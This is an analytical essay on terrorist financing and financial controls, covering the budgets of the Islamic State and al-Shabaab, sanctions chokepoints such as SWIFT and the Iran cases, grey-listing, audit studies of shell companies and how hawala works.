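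Al-Qaeda's budget fell after 2001. According to Roth and colleagues, Saudi Arabia became much more cooperative after al-Qaeda attacked targets there in May and November 2003, and the attacks also turned potential donors against the group. Its income therefore fell partly because of enforcement and partly because of its own attacks. Its expenses also fell, since it no longer had to support the Taliban. It could still find money for operations.

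*Can Bankers Fight Terrorism*, by former US Treasury officials Levitt and Bauer, cites a 2007 video in which al-Qaeda's finance chief complained that hundreds of volunteers for suicide attacks in Afghanistan "can't find the funds to equip themselves". The complaint suggests that the pressure on donors was having an effect. But the video was propaganda, and the finance chief had good reason to claim a shortage because he was trying to raise money.

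### How the Islamic State lost its income

The Islamic State did not depend on donors, because it could tax and rob the people it ruled. The best-known estimates of its budget come from a study by King's College London and the accounting firm Ernst & Young. Peter Neumann, who teaches security studies at King's, reports them in his 2017 essay *The Problem With the War on Terrorist Financing*.

| Year | Estimated budget | Main events |
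|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Under $500 million | Extortion and smuggling; first large conquests |
| 2014 | $1.9 billion | Capture of Mosul and the declaration of a caliphate |
| 2015 | Up to $1.7 billion | Oil income peaks early in the year; strikes on oil sites begin in October |
| 2016 | Under $1 billion | Strikes on cash stores; heavy loss of territory |

By mid-2014, between six and eight million people lived under the group's rule. Looting was its largest source of income that year. The capture of Mosul alone probably brought in $500 million to $1 billion, including cash that an article in International Reports (2016) puts at $400 million. Taxes, fees and tariffs raised more than $300 million. Oil earned $1–3 million a day at its peak in late 2014 and early 2015, and the American government estimated oil income at $500 million a year in 2015. The group used most of the oil inside its territory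 and smuggled some out for sale.

Bank controls could reach very little of the Islamic State's money. In 2015, frozen terrorist assets worldwide totaled less than $60 million, according to Neumann. That was about 3.5% of the Islamic State's budget for the year, and the frozen assets belonged to many different groups.

Iraq stopped paying civil servants in areas held by the group, which removed income the group could tax. It also excluded currency dealers in those areas from its US dollar auctions. RUSI's *Counter-Daesh Financing Has Been a Convenient Distraction* mentions both steps and reports that the group cut its fighters' pay and stopped using its magazines to promise welfare and services.

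From October 2015 the American-led coalition bombed Islamic State's oil installations, transport and cash stores. In January 2016 it destroyed tens of millions of dollars in one day. By that November, according to the coalition, the group had lost 62% of its territory in Iraq, 30% of its territory in Syria and an estimated 90% of its oil wells.

These pressures came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed to the pay cuts. Losing territory cut off the group's taxes from towns and its income from oil fields, whether or not the fields had been bombed. Part of the decline in income would also have happened without any strikes, because the group could loot Mosul only once. Without that windfall, its 2014 income was roughly $0.9–1.4 billion, not so far above the 2016 figure. The high estimate for 2015 suggests that other income replaced much of the windfall for a while.

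Neumann attributes the decline mostly to military action, which seems right. Bombing a cash store takes money from a group, but it is an attack, so it is little evidence of whether bank checks work. Levitt and Bauer reply that financial data from private firms helped the military choose such targets. If so, the data helped the military find the money it then destroyed from the air.

The group's need for money had grown along with its territory, because it had to pay judges, teachers and street cleaners as well as fighters. Losing income therefore weakened it as a government and an army, but did much less to prevent attacks abroad. In July 2016, when the group's budget was well below its peak, a man drove a truck he had rented for about $300 into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people.

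Since then the Islamic State has again spread its finances across many places. The FATF reports that the group buried some of its cash in Iraq and Syria and has been digging it up and smuggling it out. Its African branches raise most of their own money and support others. A regional office in West Africa reportedly collects half of what the large Nigerian branch raises and passes it to smaller branches, while an office in Somalia sends hundreds of thousands of dollars to operatives in South Africa. The FATF says these branches are considered harder to disrupt than the old core, partly because they use informal channels and fund themselves through crimes such as kidnapping and smuggling.

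### How al-Shabaab taxes Somalia

Al-Shabaab, an al-Qaeda affiliate, controls a large territory in Somalia and taxes vehicles, goods in transit, farm produce and livestock sales separately. According to the FATF, the group's intelligence service collects the money and examines how wealthy businessmen live to decide how much *zakat*, the alms required by Islam, they owe. Al-Shabaab's largest tax base includes Mogadishu, the seat of the government it is fighting.

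In 2016 United Nations monitors estimated that the group charged $1,500 for each truckload of sugar and that as many as 230 trucks passed each week. At that rate sugar alone would bring in

$1,500 × 230 × 52 = $17.9 million a year.

This is an upper estimate, since not every week would be so busy. It is still about 60% of what all of al-Qaeda raised annually before 2001.

Al-Shabaab gets its money from local people and can spend much of it locally, so it has little need of banks abroad. Inside Somalia, traders and drivers pay the group by mobile phone, and it later moves the money into accounts at local banks. Somali phone companies and banks could in principle refuse such payments, but they would have to identify the accounts first, and the group could go back to taking cash at its checkpoints. Taking control of the roads from al-Shabaab would cut its income more reliably.

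Ordinary Somalis are far more exposed to foreign controls. In 2001, they lost a large money-transfer firm to an American freeze. By 2017, Neumann writes, practically no Western bank would send cash to the country, although 40% of the population depended on money from relatives abroad. A ban on transfers from Minneapolis or London can leave a family without money for food while not affecting the tax on sugar.

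Al-Shabaab's position is common among the deadliest groups. According to the index cited by the FATF, 98% of deaths from terrorism between 2007 and 2024 occurred in countries in conflict. Not every group in those countries holds territory, but those that do can raise and spend money there beyond the reach of financial controls. They face the controls mainly when they move money in or out.

### Is it worth following the money?

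Neumann concludes that "the war on terrorist financing has failed". He argues that banks rarely know the names of the people they are supposed to stop, that most money in places such as Somalia and Afghanistan never enters a bank, and that attacks are too cheap to show up in payment data. He adds that the controls have caused banks to drop refugees, charities and whole countries, a practice known as de-risking. He blames governments for leaving the problem to finance ministries, which naturally use financial tools.

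He would choose methods to suit each group, which might mean pursuing petty criminals in Brussels and bombing oil facilities in Syria. He does not deny that money is useful to terrorists, and he accepts that the controls have probably deterred them from using the international financial system. But he argues that there is no evidence this deterrence has ever defeated a terrorist campaign.

He wrongly cites Oftedal's study as showing that over 90% of European cells were "self-funded". In fact, about 90% raised at least some of their own money, and 47% raised all of it. The correct figures still support his view that banks would struggle to spot most cells, but many cells had financial links to other people that investigators can follow.

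Levitt and Bauer reply that frozen money is the wrong measure, because governments never expected to bankrupt terrorism and often prefer to pass what they know to another country instead of freezing the money. In 2003, payments between a suspected al-Qaeda member and an unknown person in Southeast Asia led the American government to Riduan Isamuddin, the alleged mastermind of the Bali bombing that had killed 202 people the year before. Financial intelligence also contributed to the arrest of three men plotting attacks in Germany in 2007.

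Another of their examples is weaker. They say British authorities helped stop a 2006 plot to blow up airliners by tracking large transfers, disguised as earthquake relief, from a charity to three suspects. An official inquiry found that the charity could not account for all its funds but, as Oftedal notes, the inquiry could neither prove nor disprove that the charity had financed terrorism. Payment records may well have helped the police without proving where the money came from.

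Levitt and Bauer also argue that exclusion from banks forces terrorists to take risks. In 2013 police arrested an Islamic State operative travelling from Germany to Syria, whom the group had sent to make purchases in cash because its members considered bank transfers too dangerous. Carrying cash avoids banks but exposes couriers to arrest. However, the move to cash also deprives investigators of payment records, which the two former officials value most.

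The staff of the 9/11 Commission had reached a similar view in 2004. Roth and colleagues called it "essentially impossible" to cut off al-Qaeda's money completely but found that tracking it was a very effective way to locate operatives and disrupt plots. Banks can keep accurate information about their customers without guessing which ones are terrorists, and the staff thought banks were most useful when they did this, because it helped the authorities find a known suspect quickly.

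Neumann accepted in a later exchange that there had been some successes, but asked whether a handful of cases justified the whole system, and nobody answered with systematic data. His critics' examples support keeping records and searching them once there is a suspect. They give much weaker support for having banks screen everyone for signs of terrorism. Even the records may help mainly after an attack. For example, a US programme that searches international bank transfers contributed to investigations of the Madrid and London bombings but did not prevent either.

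Using payment records also requires capable investigators, and many countries lack them. The FATF reported in July 2025 that 69% of the jurisdictions assessed in the latest completed round of evaluations had major or structural deficiencies in investigating, prosecuting and convicting terrorist financiers. It also found that cash and informal brokers still carried most terrorist money, though groups increasingly combined them with online fundraising and cryptocurrency.

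## When do sanctions and bank chokepoints cut off an opponent?

Ordinary bank checks rely on thousands of firms to spot customers they should refuse. Governments can instead pressure a chokepoint, meaning a bank, company or network through which so much traffic must pass that whoever controls it can cut off many users. They often don't have to seize anything, because the intermediary drops the customer to protect itself.

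### How a dollar payment crosses borders

Large dollar payments normally settle between accounts at banks in the United States, which must obey American law, even when neither the payer nor the recipient does business there. Suppose a Turkish importer owes a Korean manufacturer $1 million, and both companies' banks keep dollar accounts at the same New York bank. On the Turkish bank's instructions, the New York bank subtracts $1 million from the Turkish bank's account and adds it to the Korean bank's. This arrangement, called correspondent banking, lets a bank pay in a country or currency it can't reach by itself.

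If a Turkish bank serves someone under American sanctions, the American government can threaten to forbid New York banks to hold an account for it. Without that account, the Turkish bank would lose the dollar business of all its customers. Such penalties on third-country firms that deal with a sanctioned party are called secondary sanctions.

A bank that cares only about profit should drop the risky customer when

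chance of losing dollar access × cost of losing it > profit from the customer.

Suppose a customer brings a bank $2 million a year, but keeping the customer could lose the bank its dollar access, which would cost it $500 million (invented figures). The bank should drop the customer once it puts the yearly chance of that loss above 2 ÷ 500 = 0.4%, so a vague threat is enough. The same threat has little effect on a small bank that does almost no business in dollars.

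Large banks know that breaking sanctions can bring fines and limits on their dollar business. In 2014 BNP Paribas, a French bank, agreed to pay almost $9 billion over dollar payments for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and for a year it lost some of its rights to process dollar payments.

### Why so many payments pass through a few hubs

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponised interdependence* why such chokepoints exist. They treat the world economy as a network of nodes, such as banks, joined by ties. A new node gains most by connecting to one that already has many ties, so well-connected nodes attract more ties and become hubs. Businesses build these hubs to save money, and governments later find they can use them for coercion.

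SWIFT is the network banks use to send one another payment instructions. European and American banks founded it in 1973 because they feared depending on a rival system owned by a single New York bank. When it began to carry messages in 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. SWIFT does not hold or move the money, but a bank without it has to find a slower and less secure way to send instructions.

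According to Farrell and Newman, a government can use a hub to watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or to shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. In 1992, SWIFT refused the FATF's request for access to its records. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained them by subpoena, helped by SWIFT's keeping a copy of its data in Virginia. Investigators could then search payments between foreign banks.

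To control a hub, a state needs legal authority over it and domestic institutions able to use that authority. American companies, for instance, carry much of the world's internet traffic, but Farrell and Newman found that the United States used this position to gather information and rarely to cut countries off, because its own laws and its policy of an open internet constrained it. Their argument also excludes markets in which many suppliers sell a commodity and nobody needs a shared network.

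### North Korea and Banco Delta Asia

In September 2005 the US Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, a "primary money laundering concern". It accused the bank of handling counterfeit currency and other criminal money for North Korea, and proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for Banco Delta Asia. Customers withdrew about a third of the bank's deposits within days, before any ban took effect. Macau's authorities took over the bank and froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts.

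The frozen sum was small even for North Korea. Banks elsewhere in Asia and in Europe did more damage by closing North Korean accounts or turning away new business, because they feared the same treatment. The cost to North Korea is hard to estimate because its government publishes no usable financial figures.

North Korea boycotted talks on its nuclear programme over the frozen money, and in October 2006 it tested its first nuclear device. In February 2007 it agreed to shut down its main reactor, and the United States agreed to settle the dispute over the money. But commercial banks refused to handle the $25 million even when Washington wanted them to. In June the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia's central bank transferred it to a Russian commercial bank.

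The pressure on this set of accounts lasted less than two years. North Korea shut down the reactor in July 2007 but tested another nuclear device in 2009, and it later found sources of income that depend less on banks, including cryptocurrency theft.

### Iran's exclusion from SWIFT

Iran was a larger target with more to lose. In 2010, 19 Iranian banks and 25 other institutions used SWIFT. In January 2012 an American campaign group led by former diplomats publicly accused SWIFT of helping Iran to pay for its nuclear programme. On 2 February a US Senate committee approved wording that would let the government penalise SWIFT. The European Union, which was also worried about the programme, banned messaging services for listed Iranian banks in March. SWIFT, which is based near Brussels, then disconnected as many as 30 of them, including the central bank.

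Iran's crude oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. Losing access to SWIFT was one cause, but the EU also stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012, and the United States pressed other buyers to cut their purchases. Iran also had trouble using what it earned, because buyers such as India and China often paid into accounts in their own countries, and Iran could spend that money mainly on goods from there.

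The exclusion lasted until early 2016, when the 2015 nuclear agreement took effect. Most large European banks still avoided doing business with Iran after that because some American sanctions remained.

Farrell and Newman judge that in 2012 the United States might have struggled to compel SWIFT to act against united European opposition. Events in 2018 suggest that the United States needed less European support than this judgment implies. After President Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored American sanctions, SWIFT cut off major Iranian banks despite the EU's objections. SWIFT said it acted to protect the stability of the financial system.

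Britain, France and Germany set up a company in 2019 to settle trade with Iran without using dollars. European exporters feared losing the American market if they used it. The company completed one transaction, and its owners closed it in 2023.

### Banks that served Russia's war economy

Russia had more ways to keep trading than Iran did. The EU barred several large Russian banks from SWIFT after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but other Russian banks stayed connected, and Russia did a growing share of its trade with China in yuan and roubles. On 22 December 2023 President Biden therefore authorised the Treasury to cut off any foreign bank that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. In June 2024 the Treasury widened its definition of that industry to include nearly everyone under its main Russia sanctions.

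Banks in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates began to delay, question or return payments from Russia within weeks of the order, before the Treasury had penalised any of them under it. China's exports to Russia were about 16% lower in March 2024 than a year earlier, according to Chinese customs data.

The fall didn't last, and China's exports to Russia rose by about 4% over 2024 as a whole. Traders had moved their payments to intermediaries and to small regional banks with little dollar business, which meant higher fees and longer delays. Total exports also include cars and household goods, so they only roughly measure what reached the arms industry, and some military supplies may have fallen further.

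The United States could have responded by cutting off a large Chinese bank, but that would have disrupted trade for American companies too. The threat was therefore most credible against medium-sized banks that needed dollars and whose exclusion would disrupt less American trade. In January 2025 the Treasury imposed sanctions on a bank in Kyrgyzstan that it accused of helping Russia evade the controls.

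### What happened when spammers lost their bank accounts

The effect of a chokepoint on a state is hard to measure because governments usually apply several sanctions at once. There are better measurements from the sale of unlicensed medicines and counterfeit software through junk e-mail. "Affiliate programmes" ran the shops and collected the payments, and spammers advertised the goods for a commission, typically 40% of each drug sale.

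At one large online pharmacy, more than 95% of revenue came through card networks such as Visa. To accept cards, a seller needs a merchant account with a bank that collects the money from the customer's bank. For a 2011 study, researchers made 76 purchases, traced them to 13 such banks, and calculated that three of the banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in spam.

Sellers could replace a blocked web address within minutes for a few dollars. A new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange, and closure of the old one could be expensive because banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days. A seller taking $100,000 a month would have as much as

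$100,000 × 0.10 × 6 = $60,000

at stake in a single account.

Several members of the same team tested whether closing accounts worked. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes how trademark owners bought goods from the shops and reported them to the card network, which identified the seller's bank and demanded that it act or face fines. The researchers combined data on about 170 complaints with results from their own test orders. They tried to place 676 orders with 40 programmes, and 429 succeeded. In nearly every case, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

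The researchers then looked at what happened the next time they tried to buy from a programme that had stopped using an account. The percentages below are grouped by bank.

| Next purchase | Pharmacies, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
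| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints mostly drove pharmacies to other banks and, at least in this small sample, did not make purchases more likely to stop altogether. For software sellers, the share of cases in which purchases stopped doubled to 38%, but that is only six of 16 accounts.

Other evidence shows that the software trade was hit much harder than the table suggests. One large manufacturer had pursued every programme that sold its products and reported each new account. In late November 2011 one programme told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for a new bank. A participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM was the trade's name for such software) and reported a week later that all the programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues found two exceptions, which stayed in business by dropping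 that manufacturer's products and selling counterfeits of other brands.

Pharmacies were also hurt, although they were richer and more numerous and the complaints against them were less thorough. Some began to demand identity documents to keep out undercover buyers, which also put off real customers. One advertiser reported that only about 10% of orders were going through. Other pharmacies disguised the type of business behind a payment. In 2010 nearly 90% of pharmacy transactions carried the correct category code, but by the last two months of the study close to 70% carried a false one.

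The study ended in 2012, so it can't show how long the software sellers stayed out of business. Later work suggests that counterfeiters more broadly adapted. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) describes middlemen who specialised in keeping card payments open for sellers of fake electronics and luxury goods. In research that won a 2018 prize from the APWG, an industry group that fights online crime, merchants quickly took evasive action when investigators traced their accounts. The middlemen charge for their services, so the pressure may still reduce the sellers' profits.

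### What a working chokepoint needs

Sanctions and bank chokepoints were most successful when the target had few substitutes for the blocked service. Iran could not build another SWIFT, and counterfeit software sellers who tried PayPal and bitcoin in 2012 found too few customers. These measures were less successful against Russia, which could pay in yuan, and against pharmacies, which could usually find another bank.

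Sanctions also work only if the intermediary would lose more by keeping the customer than it earns from the business. In 2012 the United States cut off China's Bank of Kunlun for serving Iranian banks. The bank then had no dollar access left to lose, and China continued to use it for trade with Iran. Cutting off a bank can therefore leave the opponent with a channel that further threats won't close.

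Speed matters whenever the target can find a replacement. Suppose a seller needs one month to open a new account. If each account survives for a year, the seller can take payments for

12 ÷ (12 + 1) = 92%

of the time. If complaints close each account after a month, that falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 50%. Some programmes protected themselves by using several banks at once. With two such accounts that fail independently, at least one would be working 1 − 0.5² = 75% of the time. Enforcers therefore have to find all the accounts and keep closing their replacements, as the software manufacturer did. Repetition also warns other banks that the customer will bring them trouble.

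### What grey-listing does to a country's finances

Foreign banks may do less business with a country's banks even when nobody orders them to. The FATF's grey list, for example, carries no legal penalty, but it can prompt this by making a listed country's banks look riskier and costlier to serve.

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), estimates that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP for the quarter. The study covered 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017 and used a statistical method called lasso to choose which other influences on capital flows to allow for. Some money may have moved into informal channels, but the unexplained entries in countries' international accounts rose too little to account for most of the fall.

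Their review of earlier work includes a 2019 study by the political scientist Julia Morse, which found that grey-listing cut cross-border bank inflows by around 15–16%, though her sample had only ten grey-listed countries. Because her figure is a percentage of bank inflows, it can't be compared directly with 7.6% of GDP. A study of SWIFT records found that listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments but sent about as many as before, while two studies of bank flows found no consistent effect on inflows.

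Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, arrive at a much smaller figure than the IMF study. They put the fall in inflows at 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $25 billion a quarter, the two estimates are

$25 billion × 0.076 = $1.9 billion and $25 billion × 0.013 to 0.026 = $325–650 million.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Banks can often anticipate a listing during the FATF's evaluation and may withdraw early. Lagarda and Verastegui try to isolate the additional effect of the published decision, so their estimate leaves out some of the earlier damage. They also account for more of the global conditions that move capital in and out of poorer countries. The smaller figure is the safer estimate of the listing's own effect, though the total damage from coming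 under suspicion is probably greater.

These results are compatible with Fracassi and colleagues' finding that FATF evaluations raise foreign direct investment, because every country undergoes evaluation, while the grey list includes only those with serious failings. Fracassi and colleagues also found that trade fell less between partners whose rules became more alike, which suggests that mismatched requirements cause part of the decline in trade.

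The fall in inflows affects honest borrowers and exporters as well as launderers. Lagarda and Verastegui stress that they found pressure on formal finance but did not show that laundering declines. The pressure was strongest in emerging economies and in countries most open to foreign trade and capital.

### Losing money is not the same as giving in

A government can lose a lot of income without changing its policy. In the best-known count of sanctions, the economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott judged 40 of 115 cases between 1914 and 1990 at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined those 40 in 1997 and accepted only five as successes, arguing that military force had decided 18 of the others. Most of these cases were trade embargoes, so they are an imperfect guide to modern bank sanctions. The count also leaves out governments that gave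 in to the mere threat of sanctions.

Iran is the best evidence that a financial chokepoint can help change policy. In July 2015, during the nuclear talks, its foreign minister, Javad Zarif, said the deal would depend on whether the United States lifted sanctions, and Iran's return to SWIFT was an important part of the bargain. But Iran was also under an oil embargo, and the agreement gave it a concession by letting it continue to enrich uranium within limits. The United States restored sanctions in 2018, but Iran began to exceed those limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, compared with the 3.67% the agreement allowed.

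North Korea made a concession to recover its money but kept its weapons programme. Russia went on fighting in Ukraine while its companies struggled to pay Chinese suppliers. Both governments considered these policies vital and could pass much of the economic cost on to their people.

The FATF asks much less of grey-listed countries, which only have to complete agreed reforms to get off the list. Many do, including Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa, which all left in October 2025. But a 2025 study cited by Lagarda and Verastegui argues that listing can trap poorer countries in cycles of superficial compliance.

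Governments also find it harder to remove financial pressure than to apply it. This weakens their bargaining position, because a target that expects to remain cut off after it complies has less reason to comply. Lagarda and Verastegui found that countries recovered only 40–70% of the lost inflows after leaving the grey list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have closed. European banks were similarly reluctant to return to Iran in 2016.

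## How do shell companies and informal transfers get round the banks?

Banks can turn away criminals only if they know who their customers are, and they can report only the payments they see. Shell companies hide the customer behind a company name. Hawala and Chinese underground banking move value between countries without a bank transfer for each payment.

### How a chain of companies hides its owner

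The law treats a company as a person, so it can hold a bank account or own a house in its own name. Suppose company A has an account at a London bank. Company B in Delaware owns A, and company C in the Seychelles owns B. C's only listed shareholder is a nominee, who lends their name while someone else, the beneficial owner, controls the company. The bank may have genuine certificates for all three companies and a copy of the nominee's genuine passport, and still not know who the beneficial owner is.

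Police who want the owner's name have to follow the chain one country at a time, because they cannot demand documents abroad and must ask the authorities there. If each request takes six months (an invented figure), getting through two foreign companies takes a year. Police may never learn the name if the firm that set up company C didn't ask who its customer was.

Most shell companies have lawful uses, such as holding shares in other firms. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, describes some unlawful ones. Mexico's Sinaloa cartel used shell companies from New Zealand and elsewhere to launder tens of millions of dollars of cocaine money through Latvian banks. In December 2009, a search of a plane in Bangkok found North Korean weapons on their way to Iran. A New Zealand shell company had leased the plane, and there was no information on who controlled the company.

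Ordinary drug dealers seldom use offshore companies. Levi and Soudijn (2020), in *Understanding the laundering of organized crime money*, point out that the fees and professional advice for one can quickly reach thousands of euros. Most organised criminals spend much of their cash on pleasure, pretend a relative lent them money, or mix their earnings with the takings of a real business. Better checks on shell companies would therefore do more against large frauds, corruption and sanctions evasion than against most of the drug trade.

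### How easy is it to get an untraceable company?

Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested this by posing as customers. In 2010 and 2011 they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms that set up companies for others, across 182 countries. The senders were 21 fictitious consultants who wanted to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their affairs confidential. Each email asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. The researchers randomly assigned different versions of the email to firms, so differences in the answers can be attributed to the wording.

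In 48% of replies, the firm did not ask for a certified copy of an identity document such as a passport, and 22% asked for no identification at all. The remaining 52% includes firms that refused the business. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022), a later account of the same data, gives figures that imply only about a quarter of the firms that replied asked for certified documents.

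The researchers also calculated how many firms a customer would have to approach, on average, to get one offer of a company without showing any identification:

approaches needed = 1 ÷ share of emails that produced such an offer.

On average, a customer had to approach 7.8 firms in rich countries, 12 in developing countries and 25.2 in tax havens before one offered an untraceable shell company. Tax havens therefore performed best, despite having the worst reputation. In the United States, 41.5% of the firms that replied asked for no identity documents, and only 10 of the 1,722 firms in a separate American sample asked for certified ones.

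Pressure from abroad probably explains much of the havens' good record. Findley and Gullo's team compared the laws of 61 jurisdictions between 1990 and 2015 and found that offshore centres lagged behind in 2000 but later overtook most large economies on paper. Rich countries had pushed them to reform. Firms in places with stricter laws also tended to ask for more identification, although legal differences explained only about 17% of the variation. In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues also report that firms in tax havens responded to mentions of international law.

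Elsewhere such reminders had little effect. The table gives the number of approaches needed for different kinds of email.

| What the email contained | International sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request from a low-risk country | 11.5 | 9.0 |
| Mention of the FATF's identification rule | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| Signs of corruption | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Mention of penalties (from the FATF abroad, the tax authority in the US) | 13.2 | 13.2 |
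| Signs of terrorist financing | 18.5 | 17.4 |

Citing the FATF's rule made no significant difference, so ignorance of the rule was probably not the problem. The threat of penalties mattered only in the American sample, where the email named the tax authority. The customer with the corruption profile, a consultant in government procurement from a country known for bribery, should have prompted more questions, but firms in the international sample asked this customer for certified documents less often than they asked the ordinary customer.

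The terrorism profile was a citizen of a country such as Yemen or Pakistan who worked with Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. This customer got fewer offers, mainly because more firms did not reply. Among the international firms, 58% did not answer, compared with 45% for the ordinary request, and some evidently ignored the email because it looked suspicious. Those that did answer were nearly as careless with this customer as with the ordinary one, with 13% offering a company without identification, compared with 16%.

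A criminal needs only one firm to say yes. Even with the terrorism profile, 5.4% of the international emails produced an offer of an untraceable company. If each firm decides independently, the chance of at least one offer after 50 emails is

1 − (1 − 0.054)^50 = 94%.

The researchers didn't buy the companies, so some firms might have asked for a passport before completing a sale. The researchers also sent a harmless follow-up question to the firms that had never replied, and more than 90% ignored that too, so most of them hadn't stayed silent out of suspicion.

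Findley and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new rules. A customer needed about 10 approaches, compared with 11 in the first round. They call the comparison tentative because the second list contained different firms, but it shows no sign of improvement.

### Do banks check more carefully?

An untraceable company is much more useful with a bank account, and banks face closer supervision than the firms that sell companies. For their next test, the researchers legally set up 12 shell companies and asked 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries to open accounts for them, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Companies from Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh signalled a risk of corruption, Pakistani ones a risk of terrorist financing, and Australian and New Zealand ones no particular risk.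 The companies' stated revenue ranged from $500,000 to $30 million.

Banks are supposed to examine risky customers more closely. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports that they distinguished only slightly, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies. Nor did they favour richer companies. A bank weighing profit against the chance of punishment, as in the simple model of secondary sanctions, should have responded to both risk and wealth. The paper suggests that banks may instead follow fixed routines that leave little room for judgement.

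*Behavioral Institutionalism*, an early draft by Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), reports that banks answered 3,532 of 15,563 emails. Banks ignored and refused the companies linked to Pakistan more often, but the banks that were willing to deal with them did not check them more closely. According to ICIJ, about a third of the replies that asked for identification did not specify that it had to be the beneficial owner's. A bank that accepts a representative's passport has verified a real person but may still not know who owns the money.

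The test covered only first enquiries by email, and a bank might ask harder questions before opening an account. It is therefore better evidence that banks fail to sort customers by risk than that a terrorist could easily have opened an account.

### What ownership registers can add

Governments have tried to solve the problem by making companies report their beneficial owners to a central register. Police could then look up a name without tracing the chain of ownership, and banks could check the register against what a customer told them.

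The United States passed such a law, the Corporate Transparency Act, in 2021. Its sponsor in Congress campaigned for it outside 650 Fifth Avenue, a Manhattan skyscraper with hidden Iranian owners. American prosecutors went to court over the building in 2008 but reached a settlement only in March 2026, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026). About $318 million will go to victims of terrorism sponsored by Iran.

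The law would have applied to tens of millions of companies, most of them small American businesses. After court challenges, the Treasury narrowed the reporting duty in March 2025 to foreign companies registered to do business in the United States. A company formed in Delaware doesn't have to report its owners, even though American firms did so badly in the audit. Banks must still ask corporate customers who owns them, but for most American companies they have no federal register to check the answer against.

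The European Union, by contrast, at first required its members to open their registers to the public. In November 2022 its highest court struck down that requirement as too great an intrusion on owners' privacy, and several countries closed their registers to the public. A 2024 law restores access for journalists, campaign groups and others who can show a legitimate interest. Authorities and banks never lost access, so the ruling mainly hindered outsiders who look for false entries.

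Britain has had a public register of company owners since 2016. For years nobody checked what companies entered, and Findley and colleagues found an owner listed as Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Since November 2025 new directors and owners have had to prove their identity, and existing ones were given about a year to do so. This should remove invented people, but it won't by itself expose nominees, who can prove who they are and still lie about who controls the company.

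### How hawala moves value without moving money

Hawala is a way to transfer value through brokers who settle among themselves. Suppose a nurse in London wants to send $500 to her mother in Lahore. She gives a London broker the equivalent in pounds, and the broker messages a partner in Lahore, who pays the mother in rupees out of his own funds. The London broker now owes the Lahore broker $500.

Other customers send money in the opposite direction, for instance to pay a student's rent in London. If over one month the brokers' customers send $80,000 from London to Lahore and $65,000 from Lahore to London, the two debts largely cancel out:

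$80,000 − $65,000 = $15,000.

The brokers have carried out transfers worth $145,000, but the London broker owes only $15,000. He can pay it through a bank, send goods of that value or leave the debt for next month. A bank sees at most one payment between two traders and learns nothing about the nurse or the student.

Many people use hawala because it reaches villages without a bank branch, is often faster and cheaper than a bank, and serves people who lack the papers to open an account. Aid organisations relied on it in Afghanistan after the Taliban took power in 2021 and foreign banks stopped sending money there. FinCEN (2025) told American banks in an advisory that informal transfer systems are not inherently illicit and that people use them to send money to their families. Brokers in the United States can operate legally if they register and follow the same rules as other money-transfer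 businesses.

Launderers can use the same features of hawala that help migrants. A broker who needs pounds in London to pay customers can take them from a drug dealer, whose associates then receive rupees in Lahore. Brokers have a commercial reason to accept such money, because migrants send more to poor countries than comes back, and cash from any source in the right city saves the cost of settling the difference. But brokers keep records of who owes what, and police who seize these records can sometimes reconstruct the payments.

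### The closure of Al Barakaat

On 7 November 2001 the American government froze the assets of Al Barakaat, Somalia's largest money-transfer company, and raided its offices in the United States. Officials said the company passed millions of dollars a year to al-Qaeda. Other countries and the United Nations soon froze its assets too. Al Barakaat was easier to shut down than a small hawala broker because it collected its customers' money in bank accounts and wired it to Dubai.

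Somalia had lost its central government and commercial banks ten years earlier, and many families lived on money from relatives abroad. Al Barakaat also ran telephone services and was one of the country's biggest employers. Its closure cut remittances, phone lines and internet connections, and customers lost access to money in transit. Rival companies took over much of the business in the following months.

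According to the monograph by Roth and colleagues for the 9/11 Commission, FBI agents examined the company's records in the United Arab Emirates and interviewed its founder, but could not substantiate the alleged link to terrorism. The United States took some of the company's American associates off its list in 2002. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU's freeze on a Swedish foundation connected with the company, because the foundation had had no chance to contest the evidence.

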